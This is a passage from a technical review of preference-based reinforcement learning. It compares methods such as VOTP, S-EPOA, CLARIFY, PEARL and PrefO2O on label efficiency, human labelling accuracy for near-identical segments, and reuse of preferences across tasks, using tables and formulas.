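| Walker2d, expert | 103.4 | 103.2 | 109.7 | 108.1 | 109.6 |
| Door open | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| Drawer open | 36.0 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.4 |
| Plate slide | 15.2 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 62.4 |
| Sweep into | 36.0 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

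VOTP comes close to the last column on most tasks, which suggests that its pseudo-labels are good enough for training. But LiRE, which ranks labelled segments in lists and needs neither video nor pseudo-labels, does as well or better on five of the eight tasks. VOTP is clearly better only on the Hopper replay data and plate-slide. The comparison also lacks a zero-reward control, which matters because Li and colleagues obtained good policies from wrong rewards on the kind of D4RL data it uses.

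Video encoders generally worked better than single-image encoders, especially on Walker2d and door-open, where much of the difference between segments is in the motion. Optimal transport also worked better than copying the label of the most similar labelled pair.

In a test on a real robot arm, a person gave five comparisons for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP succeeded in eight of ten attempts at lifting the banana and seven of ten at opening the drawer, while training on the human labels alone succeeded in five of ten at each. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

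### Few direct measurements of separation

Nearly all of these experiments evaluate a representation by the final policy's performance, which also depends on exploration, the amount of training data and how the policy is trained.

A few results bear more directly on whether a representation separates similar segments. REED's distillation version collapsed, for a known reason, and this is direct evidence that it lost separation. Yang and colleagues plot the vectors of Walker segments before and after fine-tuning, coloured by true reward, and the colours change more smoothly afterwards. They use t-SNE, which distorts distances, so the plot cannot show whether any particular pair moved apart. They also confirm that no direction of FB-PbRL's latent space vanishes during fine-tuning on Walker. This rules out complete collapse, but two similar segments could still have the same vector.

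On door-open, Luu and colleagues found that learned rewards correlated much more strongly with true rewards when the reward model was trained with VOTP's pseudo-labels than without them. On the real robot, they compared a successful attempt to lift the banana with a failed one. The reward model trained on five labels gave high rewards to part of the failed attempt, and the VOTP model did not. Telling a successful attempt from a failed one is the kind of distinction at issue, but this is a single example, and a difference in rewards does not by itself show how far apart the two attempts lie in the representation.

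A direct test would freeze the encoder, train a linear head on a fixed number of labelled pairs that look alike but that labellers can tell apart, and measure accuracy on other such pairs. S-EPOA and CLARIFY target these pairs more directly. S-EPOA learns skills from unlabelled behaviour before collecting labels, and CLARIFY adds losses that shape the embedding.

### What the unlabelled data cost

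Unlabelled data are easy to collect in a simulator, but a real robot has to move to produce them. At ten actions per second, the rate of the robot arm in the VOTP tests, PEBBLE's initial exploration would take 17 minutes and FB-PbRL's 5 million steps would take about 139 hours. The same recordings and pretrained model can then be used for every task on that robot, although each task needs its own comparisons and fine-tuning.

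For the four Walker tasks together, FB-PbRL used 68.5 hours of computing (18.5 for pretraining and 50 for fine-tuning), while OPRL used 44. VOTP trains in under two hours per run, but it needs a video of every unlabelled segment, and rendering these videos limited how many pairs Luu and colleagues could use. It also relies on a video network that someone else has already trained.

At four seconds per answer, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 saves a labeller two hours. If anyone can judge the behaviour, that saving would not justify 139 hours of robot time for a single task. Learning a representation from unlabelled recordings makes more sense when the recordings already exist, when many tasks can share them, or when only an expert can make the comparisons.

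## Studies with human labellers on segments that look alike

A reward model's ability to learn fine distinctions depends on the labels as well as the representation. If people cannot tell which of two similar segments is better, the model can learn little from their answers, even with an excellent encoder.

### Accuracy and the difference in return

*S-EPOA* measured how accurately people compare segments from simulated walking and running robots whose true reward was known. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second segments and chose the one that better achieved the goal. The study grouped the pairs by the difference in return, the total reward a segment collects, with 60 pairs for each size of difference. The closer the two returns were, the less often labellers picked the segment with the higher return.

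A year later, much of the same team ran a similar test in *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), letting labellers skip a pair if they couldn't tell which segment was better. In two tasks a robot arm turned a dial or hammered a nail, and in the third a simple walker moved on two legs. The segments in a pair differed in return by 300, 100 or 10 for the arm and by 30, 10 or 1 for the walker, with 20 pairs at each difference across three random seeds. As the difference shrank, labellers answered fewer pairs and made more mistakes on the ones they did answer.

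These samples are small. With 60 answers, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points. In both studies the labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks and expected this result. Their written instructions also followed the reward formula. For the walker in CLARIFY, labellers had to choose the more stable segment, breaking ties first by speed or smoothness and then by posture. The tests therefore measure how well people can judge a known formula by eye. Labellers without such instructions would probably match the reward less often.

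*DAPPER* (2025) reports a somewhat different pattern, in which similarity mainly reduced the number of answers and affected accuracy less. The researchers set a target behaviour and counted the policy closer to it as the correct answer. Participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time even on those pairs, and always right once the difference passed a certain size.

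### What an unreliable answer costs

If both answers are equally likely beforehand and a labeller is right with probability $p$, one answer provides $1 - H(p)$ bits of information, where $H$ is the entropy. A small drop in accuracy is expensive:

| Accuracy | Bits per answer | Answers that provide as much as 100 at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 1,830 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 447 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 191 |
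| 90% | 0.53 | 100 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 53 |

If each answer takes four seconds, a labeller who is right 90% of the time provides as much information in seven minutes as one who is right 60% of the time provides in two hours.

Letting people decline to answer recovers some of this loss. Suppose labellers answer 40% of very similar pairs and are right on 80% of those, roughly as in DAPPER. Each pair shown then provides 0.11 bits. If they had to guess on the rest, their overall accuracy would be 62% and each pair would provide only 0.04 bits, because nobody could tell the guesses from the real judgements. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) similarly reports that simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they could also choose "About Equal".

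Even a reliable answer adds little if the reward model could already predict it. A good rule for choosing pairs has to select those that people can compare reliably but whose results the model can't predict.

### Why disagreement sampling tends to pick close pairs

Disagreement sampling considers only the model's side of this. *S-EPOA* includes a proposition that the rule favours pairs with nearly equal returns. It assumes that each reward model in the ensemble estimates the return of each segment with an independent, bell-shaped error, and that this error has the same standard deviation $c$ for every segment. If the true returns differ by $\Delta$, the variance of the predicted preference across the ensemble is approximately

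$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

The variance is highest when $\Delta$ is zero and falls steadily as $\Delta$ grows. With $c=1$, it is 0.063 for a tie, 0.038 for a difference of 2 and 0.006 for a difference of 5. The models' reward estimates vary equally for every segment, but when the true difference is large, the models all predict the same winner.

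The paper concludes that disagreement sampling selects segments with similar and often indistinguishable behaviour, but the proposition covers only returns. It also assumes that a model's errors on the two segments are independent, which is false for near-identical clips because a network makes almost the same error on both. These errors cancel in the score gap. If they have correlation $\rho$, the error in the gap has variance $2c^2(1-\rho)$, which falls to zero as the clips become identical. Every model then predicts even odds, so the models don't disagree. Disagreement sampling should therefore prefer pairs that behave differently but have similar returns, such as a fast, jerky run and a slow, smooth one. A labeller can see that these differ but may not know which is better.

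The experiments confirm that disagreement sampling picks pairs with similar returns. In *S-EPOA*, a scripted teacher could distinguish only 24 to 36% of the pairs this method chose. Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that skipped any pair whose returns differed by less than half the average return of a segment. This teacher answered 13 to 32% of the pairs chosen by OPRL, the offline method that uses disagreement sampling, compared with 36 to 50% for MR, a plain reward model.

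Selection rules that account for the noise in people's answers can avoid some pairs that look alike. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared information-based selection with volume removal, which selects questions to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a Fetch robot, rating how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. They found the information-based questions easier in every environment. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart.

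### Comparing different skills

*S-EPOA* addresses this problem by comparing segments from different skills. A skill is a way of behaving, specified by a vector $z$ of ten numbers that the policy takes as input. Before any labels are collected, the agent practises with random values of $z$ and earns a reward for behaving differently under each skill. One value might produce a crawl and another a roll.

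Once there is a reward model, another network learns to predict $R(z)$, the total learned reward of an attempt with skill $z$. The method draws random pairs of segments and asks about those with the highest value of

$$\left(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ is the ensemble's disagreement and both terms are scaled to between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference between the skills has a value of 2. A pair with 0.6 on both measures has a value of 2.56, so the method prefers it.

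This raised the share of pairs that the scripted teacher could distinguish from 24% to 46% on a running task for Walker and from 33% to 48% on Cheetah, but by only two or three percentage points on the two Quadruped tasks. The researchers also labelled pairs from S-EPOA and three other methods themselves, with 20 labels per run and three runs per method. Their labels matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs.

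S-EPOA learned faster than the other methods in most tests, but the design of the tests favoured it. The scripted teacher answered at random when the returns of the whole attempts, not just the segments, were close. S-EPOA chooses pairs by the predicted return of whole attempts, which suits this kind of error. Its agents also practised for between 500,000 and a million steps before the first label, while PEBBLE's practised for 9,000. The longer practice helped even with ordinary disagreement sampling. S-EPOA also learned faster from a teacher that never made mistakes, an advantage that cleaner labels can't explain.

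The saving in labels was modest in the paper's experiments that varied the number of comparisons. S-EPOA scored 444 with 500 comparisons, while SURF scored 404 with 500 and 438 with 1,000. S-EPOA therefore needed about half as many labels for about the same score, but SURF's scores varied by around 100 points between runs with either number of comparisons.

### How CLARIFY learns which pairs are clear

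S-EPOA needs an agent that can practise in its environment, but CLARIFY works offline. It learns from earlier answers to predict which pairs people are likely to find clear. Its encoder turns each segment into a vector of 16 numbers, which CLARIFY uses only for this prediction. The reward model scores states and actions as usual, without the vector, so the embedding can't make it better at separating similar segments.

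The ambiguity loss trains the encoder on whether the labeller answered:

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\left[\lVert z_0 - z_1 \rVert\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\left[\lVert z_0 - z_1 \rVert\right]$$

Minimising this loss pushes the two segments' vectors apart if the labeller answered the pair and pulls them together if the labeller skipped it. The loss does not depend on which segment the labeller preferred.

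The quadrilateral loss adds this information by looking at two answered pairs at a time. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the preferred and rejected segments of one pair, and $z'^+$ and $z'^-$ those of the other:

$$L_{\text{quad}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z^+ - z'^- \rVert + \lVert z'^+ - z^- \rVert - \lVert z^+ - z'^+ \rVert - \lVert z^- - z'^- \rVert\right]$$

It is low when the two preferred segments lie close together, the two rejected ones lie close together, and the groups are far apart. In a one-dimensional example, the same distances within each pair can give very different losses:

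| Pair 1 (preferred, rejected) | Pair 2 (preferred, rejected) | Ambiguity loss | Quadrilateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.9 | −0.6 | +1.0 |

In the second row, the two pairs have opposite directions from the worse segment to the better one, and only the quadrilateral loss penalises this. The loss also provides more training signal per label, because 100 answered pairs can be combined two at a time in 4,950 ways.

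The winner of a comparison between two poor segments may be worse than the loser of a comparison between two good ones, so some combinations push training in the wrong direction. These errors seem to average out. Mu and colleagues gave 1,000 points values between 0 and 1, placed them at random, and trained their positions with the quadrilateral loss. The points ended up in a smooth order from low to high value.

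The paper's theory is less convincing. One claimed result is that the encoder with the lowest ambiguity loss places every answered pair further apart than every skipped pair. The proof assumes that the encoder can move the segments of one pair without moving any others, and an encoder that flexible would also overfit easily. Another claimed result is that minimising the quadrilateral loss leaves every preferred segment at least a distance $\eta$ from a dividing plane. But the average preferred segment lies at exactly that distance, so some must lie closer unless they all lie at $\eta$.

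CLARIFY trains the encoder with both losses. It also trains the encoder to reconstruct the recorded actions and adds a penalty that keeps the vectors near length 1. Without that penalty, the vectors could grow without limit or shrink to zero.

### Choosing pairs by distance

The first batch of pairs is random. After that, CLARIFY estimates how often labellers answer pairs at each distance in the embedding, and uses rejection sampling to favour distances where they usually do. If $\rho(d)$ is the share answered at distance $d$, the method calculates two weights,

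$$\max\left(0,\ \rho(d) - (1-\rho(d))\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\rho(d)}{1-\rho(d)}$$

It scales each to sum to one over all distances, averages them, and multiplies the result by how common each distance is. In this invented example, half of all random pairs are close together:

| Distance | Share of random pairs | Share answered | Share after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 30% | 4% |
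| Medium | 30% | 60% | 23% |
| Large | 20% | 90% | 73% |

Labellers would answer 51% of the random pairs and about 80% of those sampled by CLARIFY. CLARIFY still uses disagreement sampling on the pairs that remain, picking those on which the reward models disagree most.

CLARIFY raised the share of pairs that the scripted teacher answered to between 47 and 76% on four tasks. It also produced the best policies on all nine benchmark tasks with that teacher, and on eight of nine with a teacher that skipped more pairs. The teacher never erred on the pairs it answered, so these results show the benefit of fewer skipped questions but not of more accurate answers.

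### Results with 100 to 2,000 comparisons

Mu and colleagues varied the number of comparisons on two robot-arm tasks. The scores are success rates in percent.

| Comparisons | Dial-turn, CLARIFY | Dial-turn, baseline | Sweep-into, CLARIFY | Sweep-into, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| 500 | 77.3 | 50.5 | 68.7 | 56.7 |
| 1,000 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| 2,000 | 77.8 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 63.3 |

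On dial-turn, CLARIFY did as well with 100 comparisons as the baseline did with 2,000. On sweep-into, it needed between 100 and 500 comparisons to pass the baseline's best score. The paper labels the baseline MR, but its scores at 1,000 comparisons equal OPRL's in the main results (57.3 and 61.0) and are far above MR's (14.5 and 23.3). The baseline is therefore probably OPRL, a stronger method than MR.

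CLARIFY stopped improving after 500 comparisons. On dial-turn, it had already matched an agent trained on the true reward, which scored 76.5. On sweep-into, it still scored below the 79.4 achieved with the true reward, and 1,500 more comparisons did not help.

In an ablation on sweep-into, the score was 40.0 with neither loss, 52.8 with the ambiguity loss alone, 62.2 with the quadrilateral loss alone and 68.0 with both. With the ambiguity loss alone, the encoder overfitted early in training and scores had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. Mu and colleagues also warn of collapse, in which the loss maps ambiguous segments to the same point. Skipped pairs can form a chain in which each segment is only slightly better than the last. Pulling the segments in each pair together also pulls the two ends of the chain together, although a labeller could easily tell those apart.

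The human trial used the walking task, with 100 labels per run and three runs for each method. The researchers again did the labelling.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |
| Share of pairs answered | 63% | 53% |
| Accuracy of the answers | 87% | 67% |
| Bits per pair shown | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The last row is the share of pairs answered multiplied by the information in each answer. By that measure, CLARIFY's pairs provided more than six times as much information, mostly because the answers were more accurate.

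Three runs are too few to establish a gain of that size. The reported answer rates and their spread are consistent with individual runs of 55, 60 and 75% for CLARIFY and 45, 55 and 60% for OPRL, and these ranges overlap. The difference in return is clearer, at about three and a half standard errors. Both methods produced far worse policies than they did with the scripted teacher, whose 200 labels gave returns of 796 and 646.

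Results also depend on the quality of the recordings. Mu and colleagues improved the datasets for several tasks because every method would otherwise have failed with a teacher that skips pairs. In Yang and colleagues' later tests of FB-PbRL, CLARIFY was among the existing methods that did badly on low-quality recordings.

### What avoiding close pairs leaves unlearned

A model can still learn to rank similar segments when labellers skip near-ties. If labellers prefer a robot running at three metres per second to one running at one, the model can learn that faster is better and then rank 2.1 above 2.0 without a label on that pair. The mathematical results support this when the preference depends on one feature, since a near-tie provides very little information about that feature's weight.

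The argument fails for features that matter only when everything else is equal. A slight wobble may be the only difference between two good walks. When two segments differ greatly in return, something bigger, such as a fall, determines the label, so the label contains no information about the wobble. If a labeller skips all the close pairs, the reward model has no data from which to learn that the wobble matters. The problem grows during online training, because a good policy produces mostly good segments.

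CLARIFY's results on precise tasks are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. With 1,000 comparisons, its agents succeeded 24% of the time at inserting a peg, 27% at hammering and 29% at closing a box, while agents trained on the true reward succeeded 88%, 72% and 95% of the time. The other methods did no better, and the scripted teacher skipped close pairs for every method. Repeating the runs with a teacher that answers every pair correctly would show how much skipping close pairs affected the success rates.

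The evidence is better against the opposite extreme, always choosing the pairs most likely to be clear. When Mu and colleagues tested this, success fell from 77.5 to 61.3% on dial-turn and from 68.0 to 48.6% on sweep-into. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. Another likely reason is that answers to obvious questions are easy to predict and so add little information.

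### Summed reward or regret

These robot studies call a pair close if the two segments have nearly equal summed rewards, or returns. If people judge segments in another way, some of those pairs are easy, and some answers that count as mistakes are reasonable. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of its labellers preferred the segment with the lower return, even though the screen displayed both returns, because a segment that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. The study had only five volunteers, but the example shows that agreement with return does not always measure how well labels reflect what people want.

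Regret, the alternative that Knox and colleagues proposed, can separate segments that summed reward treats as tied. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can still collect from state $s$. Suppose each step costs 1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so $V^*$ is −5. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 and leave it three steps away, for a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Two steps in the wrong direction also cost 2 but leave it seven steps away, for a regret of 4. The summed rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts even odds. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the segment that approaches the goal.

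Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The participants first learned the rewards of the delivery game as sums of money, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short routes each. Regret predicted held-out preferences best, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed.

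The choice of model also affected how many labels were enough. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into training sets of different sizes and counted how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour. With about 180 labels or more, the regret and summed-reward models both always succeeded. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model succeeded more often. The data included extra pairs that the researchers had collected solely to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, that model produced policies worse than random movement.

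Regret is harder to use. The learner has to know how well the agent could do under every reward function it considers, which Knox and colleagues approximated with a set of policies computed in advance. The labeller also has to recognise good decisions, which is harder in a complex game like chess than in a small grid. Knox and colleagues tested people only in the grid world, so their study does not show whether regret would explain the answers on similar-looking robot clips.

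### Training labellers to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in the same delivery game. Some participants saw each route's summed reward or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these and practised with feedback, either on the same game or before moving to a new game about a spaceship. Another group saw only a reworded question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for summed reward) or reflected better decision-making (for regret).

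The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended model, without and with the intervention.

| Intervention | People per condition | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

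Without any intervention, people's answers matched regret more often than summed reward in all four experiments. That left less room for training to improve the match with regret. Learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game may also have been tiring, since participants who did this found it harder to focus than those who learned summed reward. Rewording the question made little difference for regret. In another version of the game, where actions had random results, rewording didn't significantly raise the match with the intended model.

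Showing labellers the figure is only a proof of concept, since the researchers need the true reward to calculate it. But it reduced the number of labels needed. With the matching model, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's at nearly every training-set size. Training people to use regret had the same effect, even in the new game, where their answers had not become more consistent with regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not give a single number for the labels saved.

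On the original game, by contrast, rewards learned from the labels of people trained to use summed reward did worse than those learned from the control group's labels. The training raised accuracy from 53.7 to 75.5%, which should have made each label about 50 times as informative by the formula for information per answer. But most of the randomly generated pairs contained routes of equal length, so they could not rule out a constant shift in reward that makes an agent avoid its goal. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one route reached the goal early, performance improved with every group's labels.

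Trained participants took about twice as long to finish as untrained ones. For regret in the original game, training raised the information per label from about 0.10 to 0.20 bits, so with 50 labels per person the extra time cancelled out most of the gain. Training would be worthwhile for people who label hundreds of pairs, because they need it only once.

The researchers also removed many participants for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a route that hit a sheep, the worst outcome in the game. In the experiment with reworded questions, they removed 33 of 60. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret. Learning regret may have helped people understand the game, which would be a further benefit, but the uneven removals also mean that the groups were not selected in quite the same way.

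People who had learned to use summed reward did not always agree with the answers it required. They were asked how often they agreed that the route with the higher score so far was better, and their average rating was 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The corresponding average for regret was 6.3. Training can make labels fit the usual model more closely, but some of those labels then follow a rule the labeller would not have chosen.

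## Robot experiments on reusing preferences for new tasks and people

Most of the experiments so far collected new comparisons for every task. If people have already compared 100 clips of a robot closing a window, it seems wasteful to start from nothing when the same robot has to close a drawer or when someone else gives the instructions.

A reward model for a new task can reuse weights, a representation or labels from old tasks. Reusing weights means starting training from a network fitted to the old tasks instead of from random weights. Reusing a representation means keeping the encoder and learning a new head. In both cases, people usually still answer some questions about the new task, and their answers can correct whatever doesn't fit it. To reuse labels, an algorithm matches new segments with old ones and copies the old answers across. This can work without any new comparisons, but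 then there are no new human answers to reveal when a copied label is wrong.

### Starting weights from 1.5 million old labels

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on old tasks with MAML, a meta-learning method that looks for weights that are easy to adapt:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

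Here $\psi$ denotes the starting weights, $D_i$ the comparisons from old task $i$, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $L$ the usual cross-entropy loss. $\psi - \alpha\nabla L(\psi, D_i)$ gives the network's weights after one training step on task $i$. If half the old tasks reward opening a door and half reward closing it, weights that fit the average of these tasks would give every door angle the same score. MAML instead optimizes for starting weights that a few labels can quickly adjust to reward either opening or closing the door.

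On a new task, the program returns to the starting weights after every batch of answers and adapts them again to all the answers so far. As a control, the researchers started from the same weights but kept training without returning to them. The control generally did better than PEBBLE, which starts from scratch, but worse than the full method.

The old tasks were ten Meta-World tasks in 25 variations each. A scripted teacher answered 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. The new tasks used far fewer:

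| New task | Who answered | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Window close, door close | scripted teacher | 200 each |
| Door unlock, button press | scripted teacher | 500 each |
| Drawer open | scripted teacher | 1,000 |
| Sweep into | scripted teacher | 2,500 |
| Moving a point to a goal | one person | 36 |
| Reaching with a simple arm | one person | 48 |
| Window close | one person | 64 |
| Door close | one person | 100 |

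With the scripted teacher, the method solved almost all six tasks using a twentieth of PEBBLE's original labels, saving about 15,500 comparisons per task. If people had labelled the old tasks at four seconds per answer, they would have needed about 1,700 hours, and the method would have reduced total labelling time only after nearly 100 new tasks. When the old tasks have known rewards, as they did here, a program can label them with almost no human effort.

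The person who answered the comparisons already knew the method and the tasks, and trained two policies per method on each task. PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window but made some progress on closing the door, perhaps because a robot can shut a door by slamming its arm against it. The reward model reused from old tasks favoured grasping the handle first, so reuse can also lead a reward model to favour behaviour that the new task doesn't need.

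Hejna and Sadigh also found that disagreement sampling often produced pairs that looked identical to people. They let the labeller skip pairs and, on the window and door tasks, chose half of the pairs at random. On those two tasks, the labeller skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes with the inherited reward model than with PEBBLE, probably because the robot began handling objects sooner and the clips differed more visibly.

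The researchers trained policies in simulation with scripted labels, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block, then tested them on a real Franka robot arm. When reaching, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the goal on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing, it left the block an average of 19 cm from one goal and 6 cm from another, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE. These average distances still missed the paper's thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

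### A shared space for people who want different things

Two people can disagree about where a robot should carry a mug and still notice the same things, such as its distance from a laptop. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, tried to learn these shared features by asking a different kind of question. The labeller sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. If these are $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and $\xi_3$ is the odd one out, the encoder trains on the loss

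$$\max\big(0,\; d(\xi_1,\xi_2) - d(\xi_1,\xi_3) + \alpha\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two vectors and $\alpha$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, a distance of 0.5 to the similar trajectory and 0.9 to the odd one, the loss is 0.6. Training then pulls the similar pair together and pushes the odd one away until the distances differ by the margin. A second term does the same with $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ exchanged.

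Someone who wants the mug near the laptop and someone who wants it far away should give much the same similarity answers, so one space can serve both. Each of them then compares pairs in the usual way to train a personal reward model on top. (Work on language models has pursued the same goal with a latent vector for each user.)

In a simulation of a robot arm with four relevant features, a representation learned from 1,000 similarity answers predicted held-out preferences better than any alternative. With only 100 answers, it did no better than an encoder with random weights. Representations learned from the comparisons of 10 or 50 simulated people were often worse than random ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these representations captured features that happened to correlate with those people's preferences but didn't cause them. Learning a representation from old preferences can therefore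 work poorly even when the labels are correct.

The researchers also ran a study with ten people, who each answered 100 similarity questions and made 100 comparisons. The shared space predicted the true features about twice as well as a random encoder, and reward models built on it predicted people's preferences better, although the gain was smaller than in simulation. When the researchers left one person out of the similarity training, that person's reward model still improved by almost as much. This is the best evidence here that similarity answers from one group can improve a reward model for someone new.

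The study made the task easier by telling participants which two features mattered, and it compared the space only with a random encoder. It is also unclear whether the people who helped build the space would have used their time better by giving 100 extra comparisons instead of 100 similarity answers. The encoder places trajectories that people call similar close together, so it may merge trajectories that differ only in a small flaw, and a reward model could then no longer penalise that flaw.

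### From a practice task to a model aeroplane

*Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021) used each person's own preferences in a short task, rather than features shared between people, to predict their next step in a longer one, so that a robot could fetch the right part. Nineteen students assembled a small practice object in six steps and a model aeroplane in 17, choosing their own order.

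The researchers described each step by six hand-chosen features. Two recorded whether the step used the same part or tool as the one before, and the other four described how early or late physically or mentally demanding work came. They fitted each person's weights to the order that person chose in the practice task, then used them to predict the person's order for the aeroplane. The data were demonstrations rather than comparisons, but preference transfer also depends on the assumption that a person's weights stay the same between tasks.

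The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, against 54.3% for choosing at random among the possible steps, but the same six features with random weights reached 82.8%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the features and the rules of assembly. The personal weights added 3.8 percentage points, or about two thirds of a step per aeroplane. They helped more at the start, correctly predicting the first step for 11 of the 19 people, whereas guessing would be right a third of the time.

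A fairer baseline would use weights averaged over the other participants, because both predictions would then reflect common habits, such as finishing one part before starting another. The method also needed some information about the target task, which people provided by trying each step and rating its effort.

### Copying labels by matching distances

The optimal transport in VOTP copies labels between segments that lie close together. Across tasks, closeness may mean little, because the same coordinate can record the position of a window in one task and a drawer in the other. *Zero-shot Preference Learning for Offline RL via Optimal Transport* (2023), whose method became known as PEARL when it appeared at a conference in 2024, avoids this problem by comparing only distances within each task. It looks for the matching $T$ that minimises

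$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big| d(x_i,x_{i'}) - d(y_j,y_{j'}) \big|^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}$$

where the $x$ are source trajectories, the $y$ are target trajectories and $T_{ij}$ is the share of mass that connects $x_i$ with $y_j$. The minimum is the squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two sets.

Suppose a labeller preferred window trajectory A to B and B to C. The distances are 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 5 between A and C. Drawer trajectories U, V and W have the same distances:

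| Matching | Mismatch between A and B | Mismatch between B and C | Mismatch between A and C | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–U, B–V, C–W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–V, B–U, C–W | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The algorithm picks the first matching and infers that people would prefer U to V and V to W. It doesn't require measuring the distance between a window trajectory and a drawer trajectory.

PEARL needed only four source trajectories, two from an expert and two random. The copied labels agreed with the true reward 63 to 87% of the time, averaging 74.9%, and accuracy fell as the tasks became less alike. By the formula for information per answer, a label that is right 75% of the time provides about a third as much information as one that is right 90% of the time. Copied labels may lose even more, because the matching can make the same mistake on every trajectory of a certain kind, and collecting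 more copies won't average that out.

The target recordings also depended on labels. On Meta-World, they came from PEBBLE runs that had used 2,000 to 8,000 scripted comparisons on the target task. PEARL didn't use these labels directly, but they had shaped the behaviour in the recordings. Li and colleagues showed that an offline policy can do well with good recordings even when the reward is wrong.

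### PrefO2O and the difference between two segments

PEARL matches raw states and actions, so each must have the same number of coordinates in both tasks. *PrefO2O* instead matches pairs of segments in a learned latent space. The difference between a direct approach and a clumsy one could be similar for a drawer and a window, even though clips of the two may look nothing alike.

Before the target task begins, the method trains three components together on the source comparisons:

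1. A trajectory encoder turns each segment into a vector $z$. A small adapter for each task converts its states and actions to a common size, and shared layers process the steps and average them.
2. A variational autoencoder takes the difference between the two vectors in a pair, $\Delta z = z_A - z_B$, compresses it into a latent vector $e$ with some added noise, and tries to reconstruct $\Delta z$. Additional losses give $e$ a similar mean and spread on every source task and train a classifier to read the labeller's answer from it.
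3. A reward model learns to score $z$ from the same answers.

On the target task, the agent starts from the trained encoder and reward model and learns online with PEBBLE, while the autoencoder stays frozen. The program encodes new pairs, matches them with the source pairs by the Gromov–Wasserstein method, and gives each new pair the label that accounts for most of its matched mass.

Each copied label also has a confidence weight,

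$$w = \max_\ell\, \bar p_\ell \;\times\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{D}{\bar D}\right)$$

where $\bar p_\ell$ is the share of matched mass with label $\ell$ (first better, second better or a tie), $D$ is the error in reconstructing the new pair's $\Delta z$, and $\bar D$ is the average error on source pairs. A large error suggests that the pair is unlike anything in the source tasks.

| Matched mass: first better / second better | $D/\bar D$ | Weight |
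|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 90% / 10% | 2 | 0.12 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The last label is a coin toss, yet it keeps more than half the weight of the first. VOTP discards such labels.

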